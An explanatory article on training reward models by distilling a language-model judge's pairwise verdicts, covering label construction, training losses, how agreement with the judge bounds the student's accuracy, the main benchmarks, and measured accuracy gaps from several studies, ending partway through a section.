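# How closely reward models trained on a language-model judge's labels reproduce the judge's accuracy

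## What does it mean to distil a judge into a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model first learns what a good answer is from people, who repeatedly pick the better of two answers.

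Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often give a large language model a question and two answers and have it pick the better one. A language model in this role is called a *judge*. Training a reward model on the judge's verdicts is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The resulting *distilled reward model* is usually much smaller than the judge and much cheaper to run. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, call this "standard practice". The distilled model can be less accurate than the judge, meaning that it picks the answer that is actually better less often.

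The practice began at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model use short written principles to compare pairs of answers to harmful requests. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and described this step as distillation. In *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google trained a reward model without human labels and tested the result on summarising Reddit posts and on two kinds of dialogue. They also note that training a reward model on AI labels "can be viewed as a form of model distillation".

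### The pipeline

The developer starts with a collection of prompts and samples two answers to each, from one model or several. Zhou and colleagues used models of different families and sizes so that the answers would vary in style and quality. Bai and colleagues sampled both answers from the model they were about to train so that, at least early in that training, the reward model would score answers similar to those it had learned from. Instead of sampling new answers, Lee and colleagues took answer pairs from existing datasets of human comparisons and replaced the human labels with the judge's.

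Next the judge labels each pair. The number of pairs varies. Zhou's group used 10,000 examples, and *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports reward models trained on 20,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

The third step is to train the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the rest of the network condenses the prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and the new layer can be as simple as a weighted sum of them.

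Last comes the training of the *policy*, the language model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy towards higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point:

expected reward − τ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

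KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model scores highly. The judge isn't used in this last step, so it affects the policy only through the reward model.

### How a judge produces a label

Lee and colleagues mainly used PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google language model, as their judge. For the summarisation task, the prompt opens with instructions, optionally gives a worked example or two, then presents the Reddit post and two candidate summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The natural next token (a word or piece of a word) is "1" or "2". The researchers read off the probability the model assigns to each, rather than having it write one, and rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. A result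 of 0.7 and 0.3 means that the judge favours the first summary, but not decisively. These rescaled probabilities are called a *soft label*, while a label that records only the preferred summary is called a *hard label*.

The judge can also write out its reasoning before choosing. In that case, the prompt ends by asking it to explain which summary is better. The researchers append its explanation and then "Preferred Summary=" to the original prompt, and read the two probabilities as before.

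Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the order of the two summaries can affect the label. When Lee's group swapped the summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18% of cases. PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version they tried, did so in 56%. To reduce this bias, they run every pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the label is 0.7. A judge that went purely by position might give A 0.9 and then 0.1, and the label would be 0.5, which correctly reflects that the judge provided no information about which summary is better.

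### The training loss

For a prompt x, let y_w be the answer that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score. The standard training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The assumption is that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Applying σ to this difference gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that y_w wins, and the loss shrinks as that estimate approaches 1.

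With soft labels there is no plain winner. If q is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and d is the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss becomes

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

which reduces to the earlier formula when q is 1.

If the reward model gives the first answer in a pair 1.2 and the second 0.4, then d is 0.8 and σ(d) is 0.690, close to the judge's label of 0.7. With natural logarithms, the soft-label loss is 0.7 × 0.371 + 0.3 × 1.171, or about 0.6111. The lowest possible loss against a label of 0.7 is 0.6109, which is above zero because the label is itself uncertain. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general result that, up to a constant that depends only on the label, this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction. Here the divergence is about 0.0002.

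Rounding the judge's label up to a hard 1 lowers the loss on the same pair to 0.371 but pushes the scores apart much harder. The push on the score difference equals the label minus the predicted probability, which is 0.01 with the soft label and 0.31 with the hard one. With the soft label, the push stops when the difference reaches log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. With the hard label, this pair would keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely, and only the other pairs in the dataset or the end of training limit the difference. Zhou and colleagues criticize the hard-label loss because it treats a narrow win and a decisive one the same.

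Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones, though they describe the improvement only qualitatively. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, it had normally named a winner by the end, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 even in close cases. They clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%. Without the clamp, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The arithmetic above suggests that clamping moderates the responses because a label of 0.6 calls for a score difference of 0.4, compared with about 4.6 for a label of 0.99.

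Pairwise data can only determine the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and it need not mean the same thing for two different prompts.

### Why developers accept a copy

A judge could score the policy's answers directly, without a reward model, though the usual objection is that this is expensive. Lee's group also tried this method, prompting a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10.

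The judge's labels are a one-off expense. Lee and colleagues estimate about $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, which covers judging the pair in both orders with written reasoning, against roughly $0.67 for a human label. At $0.06 each, labelling all of the roughly 92,000 pairs in their summarisation dataset would cost around $5,500. Policy training needs far more verdicts. Theirs made eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts. At one summary per post in each pass, that is more than 900,000 summaries, about ten for every labelled pair. Training again with a different setting would add another 900,000, but the developer could score them with the same reward model and would not need new labels.

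Speed also matters, because each training step has to wait for its scores. A judge that reasons in writing produces hundreds of tokens per verdict. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this takes orders of magnitude more compute than the single prediction a scalar reward model makes.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving with a close relative of a distilled reward model, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model using labels from GPT-4o. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts needed 10.7 times as much judging time during policy training. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), which trains models to check factual claims, kept a 32-billion-parameter judge in the loop. Because each policy output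 required several calls to the judge, the project cut its training set from about 17,000 claims to about 5,000, but a run still took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Neither project used a frontier model as the judge in the loop, which would presumably require more compute.

Developers distil a judge to save computing power, so those with enough of it can use the judge directly, as some of the best-funded do. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all learned from judges that generate text during policy training, even though Bradley–Terry reward models "remain the default" among learned scorers.

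### What changes between judge and student

The student in Lee's summarisation experiment was somewhat less accurate than its judge, and the two differed in much more than their parameter counts.

| | Judge | Distilled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS |
| Input | Instructions with criteria, the post, both summaries | The post and one summary |
| Written reasoning | Up to 512 tokens | None |
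| Output | A probability for each summary | One number |

Size is the most visible difference and the easiest to remove. Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which PaLM 2 XS was both judge and student. In the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on an industrial recommendation system, the reward model even starts from the judge's trained weights. It learns from three grades of quality rather than from pairs, so it uses a ranking loss over whole lists. The other differences in the table would remain even if the two models were the same size.

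The reward model isn't given the judge's criteria. Lee's prompt for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each, but the reward model has to infer this standard from thousands of labels. This is harder in *Constitutional AI*, where each label came from one of 16 principles drawn at random and the reward model's input doesn't include the principle. Two similar pairs could get different labels because different principles were drawn, so the best the reward model can learn is a blend of all 16.

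The judge also receives both answers together. If two summaries are identical except for one wrong date, the judge can find the date by comparing them. The student scores each summary separately, and the difference between the scores gives the ranking. To rank the pair correctly, it must give the summary with the wrong date a lower score without comparing it to the other, in a single pass and without writing out its reasoning.

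## How is closeness to the judge measured?

A distilled reward model can disagree with its judge without being less accurate, because the judge makes mistakes too. Measuring closeness therefore requires both accuracy and agreement. *Accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which a model picks the answer marked better in the *reference labels*, which come from human raters or a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Agreement* is the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the same answer as its judge, right or wrong. Agreement can be measured without reference labels, using only the judge's verdicts on pairs kept out of training.

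### What agreement implies about accuracy

When there are only two answers to choose from, a student that departs from a correct verdict is wrong, and a student that departs from a wrong verdict is right. Let a be the judge's accuracy, f the agreement, and x the share of all pairs on which the judge is right and the student departs from it. The student departs on 1 − f of the pairs in total, so it corrects the judge on 1 − f − x of them. Its accuracy is

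(a − x) + (1 − f − x) = a + 1 − f − 2x

Only x is unknown. It can't exceed a or 1 − f. It also can't fall below zero, or below a − f, because the judge's wrong verdicts can absorb at most 1 − a of the departures. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a + f − 1| ≤ student's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − f|

Suppose the judge is right on 780 of 1,000 pairs and the student agrees with it on 900. The student gets 680 pairs right if all 100 disagreements are on pairs the judge got right, and 880 if they are all on pairs the judge got wrong. A student with 90% agreement can therefore be as much as ten percentage points less accurate or more accurate than its judge.

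If the student's 100 disagreements with the judge are independent of the judge's errors, 78 of them fall on correct verdicts and 22 on wrong ones, so the student gets 724 of the 1,000 pairs right. In general, if the judge's accuracy is a and the student agrees with it on a fraction f of pairs, the student's accuracy is af + (1 − a)(1 − f). This is (1 − f)(2a − 1) below the judge's accuracy, or 5.6 percentage points here.

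It is often doubtful that the student's departures are independent of the judge's mistakes. Some pairs are hard for both models, so the departures would fall on wrong verdicts more often than chance. To match the judge's accuracy, the student has to split its departures equally, 50 on the 220 wrong verdicts and 50 on the 780 correct ones, which makes it about 3.5 times as likely to depart from a wrong verdict as from a correct one. Training on the judge's labels makes this harder because it also teaches the student the judge's errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where small networks learned from large ones to classify sprays of particles. Distillation pulled students towards their teachers' mistakes on inputs where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, although overall it removed many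 more mistakes than it added.

The same bounds also limit how much the two models can agree, given their accuracies. If the judge scores 78% and the student 75%, they could agree on anywhere from 53% to 97% of pairs. Accuracy guarantees high agreement only when both models are close to perfect. At 98% and 97%, they must agree on at least 95% of pairs.

Agreement also doesn't account for confidence. If a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.55 and a student gives it 0.45, they disagree, whereas a judge at 0.99 and a student at 0.55 agree. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the judge's probabilities to the student's is 0.02 in the first case and 0.54 in the second, so the pair that disagrees is closer by this measure. The divergence is the better measure for a student trained on soft labels, but it requires the judge's probabilities to be meaningful.

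### Fidelity and generalisation

Researchers who study distillation in general call agreement with the teacher *fidelity* and accuracy on unseen data *generalisation*. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, an image classifier was distilled into a student with the same architecture, which could in principle have matched it perfectly. As synthetic images were added to the distillation data, fidelity rose, though it stayed below 80%, and the student's accuracy fell. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, and it lost that advantage as it matched the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, higher fidelity came with slightly higher student accuracy. That case is closer to a strong judge and a small reward model, because the teacher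 has learned a good deal that the student hasn't.

Much of the student's mismatch with its teacher came from the training process, which didn't find a near-perfect copy even though one existed. In a simpler experiment, again with identical architectures, a student that started from random weights matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When the researchers started the student's weights three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, it matched on nearly 100%.

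Stanton and colleagues also warn that a high agreement figure can be misleading. Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% agree on at least 70% of inputs even if neither learned from the other. As a control, they distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher by the same procedure. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A student trained without the teacher agreed with it on 73.6% of images, and the most heavily distilled student agreed on 76.5%. For a distilled reward model, the equivalent control would be a second reward model trained on another judge's labels for the same pairs.

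Later studies disagree about how much fidelity matters. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students only a fraction of their teachers' training data. The students that gained most from distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. They therefore revise Stanton's conclusion, arguing that most of the benefit comes with matching the teacher but that a perfect match is unnecessary. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that certain systematic departures from the teacher are desirable.

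The evidence from language models is less favourable to fidelity. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested whether students that agreed more with their teacher performed better. The correlation was not statistically significant on four of six mathematics test sets and was negative on the other two (−0.63 and −0.37). These figures don't apply directly to reward models, because two models that both fail a mathematics problem can give different wrong answers, while two that both rank a pair of responses wrongly must agree.

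Papers still usually report only the student's score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes a "retention assumption", the belief that a student that matches its teacher on the main metric must have kept the ability behind it. Wang's list of 50 papers illustrates the pattern but isn't a systematic count. It includes a test of distilled code models in which student and teacher behaved differently in up to 62% of cases, a difference that accuracy had not revealed.

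Many papers on distilled reward models report the student's accuracy on a public test set but not its agreement with the judge that labelled its training data. Readers then can't tell whether the student copied a mediocre judge closely or a good judge poorly. Measuring that agreement on a test set of 3,000 pairs would cost about $180 with GPT-4 as the judge, at the 2023 price of about $0.06 per pair.

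### How often the judge agrees with itself

An agreement of 85% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the judge is. *Self-agreement* is how often a judge repeats its own verdict when asked again or shown the answers in the other order. It is the natural benchmark for a student's agreement with the judge, although the student's agreement can be somewhat higher.

How often a judge agrees with itself does not determine how often a reward model can agree with it. Suppose that on every pair the judge picks one of the two answers 90% of the time. Two runs then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a reward model that always picked the judge's more frequent answer would match a fresh run 90% of the time. If the judge instead always gave the same verdict on 64% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, its self-agreement would also be 82%, but no reward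 model could match it more than 82% of the time. Running the judge several times on each pair would show which case applies.

A reward model that scores each answer on its own can't reproduce a judge's preference for whichever answer came first. If the judge's choice flips with the order on 18% of pairs, as PaLM 2 L's did, the reward model can match at most 91% of verdicts taken in a random order (all of the 82% that don't flip and half of the 18% that do). Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes this source of disagreement. The verdicts used for testing should therefore come from the same procedure as the training labels.

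A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates how far to trust a panel of judges' verdict, based partly on how much the judges' probabilities shift when the answers swap places or the written criteria change. In one test set, drawn from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, the majority of a 17-judge panel contradicted the reference label on 34% of comparisons. Among the half of these comparisons that the method rated most reliable, the majority still contradicted the label on 19.5%.

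### The share of the gap recovered

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how much the student owes to its judge, since a good base model may have been able to rank most of the pairs already. The *share of the gap recovered* corrects for this:

(student's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (judge's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

In an invented example, the base model scores 60% when prompted to choose between answers, the judge scores 78%, and the trained student scores 72%. The student has gained 12 of the 18 points between the base model and the judge, or 67%. Dividing 72 by 78 gives 92% of the judge's accuracy, but that figure includes accuracy the base model had before training.

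The share of the gap recovered depends on the baseline. A base model with a new, untrained scoring layer would presumably score about 50%, and measured from that baseline, the same student has recovered 79% of the gap. The measure also becomes unstable when the judge's lead is small. If the base model scores 76% and the judge 78%, each point of student accuracy changes recovery by 50 percentage points. On a test of 500 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 78% is about 1.9 points, so the result would be mostly noise. Values above 100% mean that the student is more accurate than its judge, and negative values mean that training made it less accurate than the base model.

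### The test sets

Most results in later sections come from five public test sets. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor, built mostly from prompts that people had written to chatbots and that no earlier test had used. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) focuses on small errors and on style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) contains difficult pairs for testing judges.

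| Test set | Size | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | The answer that people verified as better, such as working code over buggy code | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers | Depends on the domain | 25% in most domains |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, nine pairs each | The answer without the error, or the appropriate choice between helping and refusing | 50% |
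| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | The voter's choice | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | The answer that passes an automatic check | 50% on pairs |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | The answer that matches a known solution or passes tests | 50% for a reward model, 25% or less for a judge |

JudgeBench shows each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A reward model's verdict doesn't depend on the order, so it never loses points under this rule. Comparing a judge with its reward model on JudgeBench therefore somewhat overstates the reward model's relative accuracy, particularly if the judge is sensitive to order.

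In RewardBench 2, a program checks each answer to the precise-instruction questions (such as "Answer without the letter u"). For factual questions, two language models assess the answers, and Malik and colleagues keep a label only when both agree. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those models could therefore score too high on these questions. The two-way bounds also need adjusting, because with four answers a student that departs from a wrong verdict can still pick a wrong answer. If it spreads its departures evenly, the student in the earlier example would be right 70.9% of the time instead of 72.4%.

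RM-Bench tests whether reward models favor correct answers regardless of presentation. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the reward only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer earned 4.66. The benchmark includes short, detailed, and detailed Markdown-formatted versions of every right and wrong answer, with the Markdown adding features such as headings and bullet points. In *easy* pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in *normal* pairs the styles match, and in *hard* pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. Skywork-Reward, one of the best models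 in 2024, scored 46.6% on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The judge's prompt also has to stay fixed. In PPE, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% on the correctness pairs with one standard judging prompt and 59% with another. The relevant accuracy is therefore the judge model's accuracy with the prompt that produced the training labels.

These tests differ in how well they still separate models in 2026. RewardBench leaves little room for improvement. Its best open model scored 89.0% in 2024, and several exceeded 96% on the chat section. Frick and colleagues found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training. RewardBench 2 left more room for improvement in 2025, when the leading reward model scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on precise instructions. Researchers were still using RM-Bench to test for style bias in September 2026.

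JudgeBench's pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, and a frontier model of late 2026 can probably solve most of those questions. If so, JudgeBench is still useful for testing small reward models but much less useful for ranking the best judges. PPE's human voters disagree with one another, which limits the accuracy any model can reach on their votes. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling from such disagreement at between 60% and 70% on some older sets of human preferences. A judge and its student can both reach that ceiling while still differing on many pairs.

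## How large is the gap when both take the same test?

On test items that resemble its training data, a distilled model usually scores one to four percentage points below its judge. On a public benchmark, a small reward model trained on 10,000 pairs scored twelve points below its judge. Some studies that report both scores don't compare them cleanly, because they tested the judge and the distilled model on different samples. Several of the distilled models also aren't strictly reward models, because they write out a verdict or read both answers at once.

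### Against the judge's own labels

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions, paired up answers from 11 open language models, and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair. They trained on 100,000 of the questions and tested on the other 5,000. The answer with the higher score wins and equal scores make a tie, so there are three possible verdicts.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, used this dataset to test whether a student needs to write its verdict. They trained three students on the same labels. The first was Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, which learned to write its verdict. The second was the same model with a new output layer that gives the verdict directly, much as a reward model's output layer gives a score. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about a twentieth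 of Vicuna's size, which reads text but doesn't generate it.

They repeated the comparison on Prometheus, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded single answers against written criteria. On this dataset, the students with an output layer predict a number for one answer at a time, much as a reward model does.

| Model | Verdicts matching the JudgeLM labels | Correlation with the Prometheus grades |
|---|---|---|
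| Vicuna 7B, writing its verdict | 82.4% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna 7B, new output layer | 82.2% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, new output layer | 81.3% | 0.835 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 0.636 |
| A later GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 0.742 |

Replacing text generation with an output layer barely reduced performance on the first test and slightly improved it on the second. The F1 scores on the JudgeLM set, which appear to give the three verdicts equal weight, show a somewhat larger drop. The Vicuna that generates text scored 71.8, the one with the output layer 70.1, and DeBERTa 68.3.

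The 84.2% in the bottom row indicates how well a later version of GPT-4, prompted by Huang's group, reproduces the verdicts of the version that produced the original labels. The labels aren't purely GPT-4's either, because Zhu's group checked the test set and re-annotated it to match human preferences. With those two reservations, the students scored two to three points lower. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdict stayed the same on only 85.8% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, which suggests that a good part of the remaining mismatch comes from GPT-4's own inconsistency.

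On Prometheus, all three students predicted the original GPT-4's grades better than the later GPT-4 did. The students had learned from many examples how the original judge used its scale, while the later version had only the prompt.

The three students also agreed more with one another than with the later GPT-4. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 score was 83 to 85 between any two students' verdicts, but only 64 to 65 between a student's and the later GPT-4's. On Prometheus, the correlations were at least 0.95 among the students and about 0.63 with GPT-4. Models that differ twentyfold in size therefore learned to judge in nearly the same way from the same labels. Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is essentially a classifier fitted to its training set.

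Differences of about a point between studies mean little here. For the same 7-billion-parameter student, which Zhu's group released, Huang's group measured 82.4% agreement, while Zhu's group reported 81.1% without reference answers.

### Against human labels

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison against human labels in *How2Everything*, a study of step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks. Their judge, GPT-5, compares a procedure with a reference version from the web and decides whether the procedure contains a failure serious enough to prevent the reader from reaching the goal. Three trained annotators labelled 200 procedures, and GPT-5 matched their majority verdict on 83.0%. The researchers then trained Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 73,000 of GPT-5's annotations. Qwen matched the human majority on 80.5% of the same 200 procedures and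 agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5%.

In counts, these three percentages mean that GPT-5 was right on 166 procedures, the student was right on 161, and they disagreed on 19. With only two possible verdicts, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the student got 12 procedures wrong that GPT-5 got right, and 7 right that GPT-5 got wrong.

The student disagreed with 21% of GPT-5's wrong verdicts but only 7% of its correct ones. If its disagreements had been unrelated to whether GPT-5 was right, it would have scored 76.7%, nearly four points lower than it did. The accuracy gap between the two models is too small to establish with 200 items. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time.

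Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues on 84.7% to 88.5% of the procedures, so GPT-5 was just below the human range and the student was a little further below. The student fell behind GPT-5 mostly on procedures that contained a failure, where it scored 79.6% against GPT-5's 83.7%.

Lee and colleagues give the corresponding figures for true reward models, with PaLM 2 L as the judge and PaLM 2 XS as the student. They also trained reward models of the same size on human labels.

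| Task | Judge | Reward model trained on the judge's labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives gaps of 3.8, 1.3 and 2.4 points, but the two columns come from different samples. The researchers measured the judge on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task from the training data, so they could try out prompts quickly, and measured the reward models on held-out data. For summaries, they also restricted the judge's sample to pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and they describe no such filter for the reward models. The high-confidence pairs are presumably easier, so the judge would probably score below 78.0% on the reward model's test, and the gap for summaries on the same test is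 probably smaller than 3.8 points.

The judge's figures have a second, smaller advantage because each is the best result from ten or more prompts tried on the same sample, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winning prompt's accuracy. The gap for helpful dialogue is also about the size of the sampling error, since an accuracy near 68% on that dataset's roughly 2,000 test examples has a standard error of about one point.

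Depending on the prompt, the reward model can even score higher than the judge. With the plainest prompt, the judge's labels for summaries matched human raters 76.1% of the time, and the reward model trained on them scored 77.9%. The more detailed prompt produced better labels by the researchers' measure, but the reward model trained on those labels scored 3.7 points lower than the first.

On helpful dialogue, a reward model trained on human labels reached 76.0% (last column of the table), while one of the same size trained on AI labels reached 67.8%, so model size doesn't explain the lower score. The model trained on AI labels was only 1.3 points behind its judge, so most of the 8.2-point gap was already present in the labels. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the test labels came from the same collection as the human training labels.

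In Lee's summary results, PaLM 2 XS matched human raters on 62.7% of pairs when prompted to act as a judge, and PaLM 2 L matched them on 78.0%. The trained reward model reached 74.2%, closing roughly 75% of the gap between the two. The true share may be higher, since the reward model was apparently tested on the harder set.

### A deployed student

LinkedIn checks its search results with a distilled judge, described in *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The original judge, based on OpenAI's o3 model, grades from 0 to 4 how well a job posting or member's profile fits a search query, following a written policy that LinkedIn's product staff maintain. LinkedIn trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 312,000 of these grades. The student writes its grades as text, in the same format as the original judge.

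The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, weighted by how far apart two grades are:

κ = 1 − (average difference between the two graders) / (average difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the two graders gave identical grades, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them independently of the other.

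On job searches, the judge's kappa with human experts was 0.76 and the student's was 0.72. On people searches, the judge's was 0.77 and the student's was 0.73. In both cases, the student's disagreement with the experts, as a share of the disagreement expected by chance, was about 4 percentage points higher than the judge's. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.78 on job searches and 0.83 on people searches. The student's agreement with its judge, reported for people searches, was 0.81.

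Some of the judge's lead may come from how LinkedIn built the test. The team repeatedly revised the judge's policy by comparing its grades with experts' grades on a few hundred examples, and it corrected some of the experts' grades after finding that they differed from the judge's. The judge's kappa on people searches rose from 0.67 to 0.77 during this process. The team then measured the student against the experts' grades too, but any tailoring of the policy to those examples would have helped the student only indirectly.

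The student loses some agreement but makes grading much cheaper. The judge costs 92 times as much to run as the student, and LinkedIn estimates that human grading would cost at least 154 times as much. The student can grade tens of millions of results a day, and LinkedIn uses it to compare versions of its search engine before release and to monitor the live one.

The gap was much wider at first, when the student's kappa on people searches was 0.54. Kappa rose to its final level after several changes, including more training examples with low grades, a better judge, and updating all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. Le and colleagues then distilled the student into a model with fewer than 0.6 billion parameters, which grades a result by predicting a single token and is fast enough to run during a live search. Its kappa with the 8-billion-parameter student was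 0.77, so the second distillation lost some agreement too.

### On public benchmarks

The student models discussed so far were tested on the same kind of material they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which were built separately from its training data. To make the training data, they took 10,000 prompts from an existing preference dataset and generated new answers with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judge compared two answers at a time, scoring each from 1 to 10 without giving an explanation, and the higher score won. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. This is the baseline for the researchers' own method, and they ran it once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

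| Test and judge | Student before training | Student after training | Judge | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, GPT-4o | 57.3 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 52% |
| RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | 57.3 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 55% |
| RM-Bench, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 55.9 | 67.6 | 29% |
| RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B | 51.1 | 56.7 | 69.1 | 31% |

The student scored about 12 points below its judge in all four cases. It recovered about half the gap on RewardBench but less than a third on RM-Bench, where it scored only about six points above guessing. The choice of judge made little difference. Qwen3-14B was 1.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on both tests, and its student beat GPT-4o's by 1.5 points on RewardBench and 0.8 on RM-Bench.

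Even the 52% is somewhat generous, because part of the student's gain only brought it up to the level of guessing. Before training, it scored below 50% on two of RewardBench's four sections. The average also combines very different results. After training, the student beat GPT-4o on reasoning but did worse than before on difficult chat questions.

Two smaller tests show that the gap depends heavily on the material. On IFBench, which tests whether a model recognises the answer that follows detailed instructions, GPT-4o scored 50.8% and its student 50.2%. On EvalBiasBench, which consists of pairs designed to trigger common judging biases, GPT-4o scored 70.0% and the same student 30.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

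The answers in the training pairs probably account for part of the shortfall. They all came from fairly small models, so the student saw few strong answers and few subtle mistakes in otherwise good ones. Zhou's group also argues that independently sampled answers tend to differ in length, format and style, and that a student can learn to rely on these features instead of quality.

The researchers also trained the same 3-billion-parameter model, with the same loss, on answer pairs and labels from the original preference dataset. It scored 73.8 on RewardBench and about 63.1 on RM-Bench. This left it 8.6 points behind GPT-4o on RewardBench and 4.5 behind on RM-Bench, compared with 12.1 and 11.7 for the student trained on GPT-4o's labels. A reward model of this size can therefore get much closer to GPT-4o on RM-Bench than the distilled one did. Because the run changed both the answers and the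 labels, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better answers alone.

### Why the gaps differ

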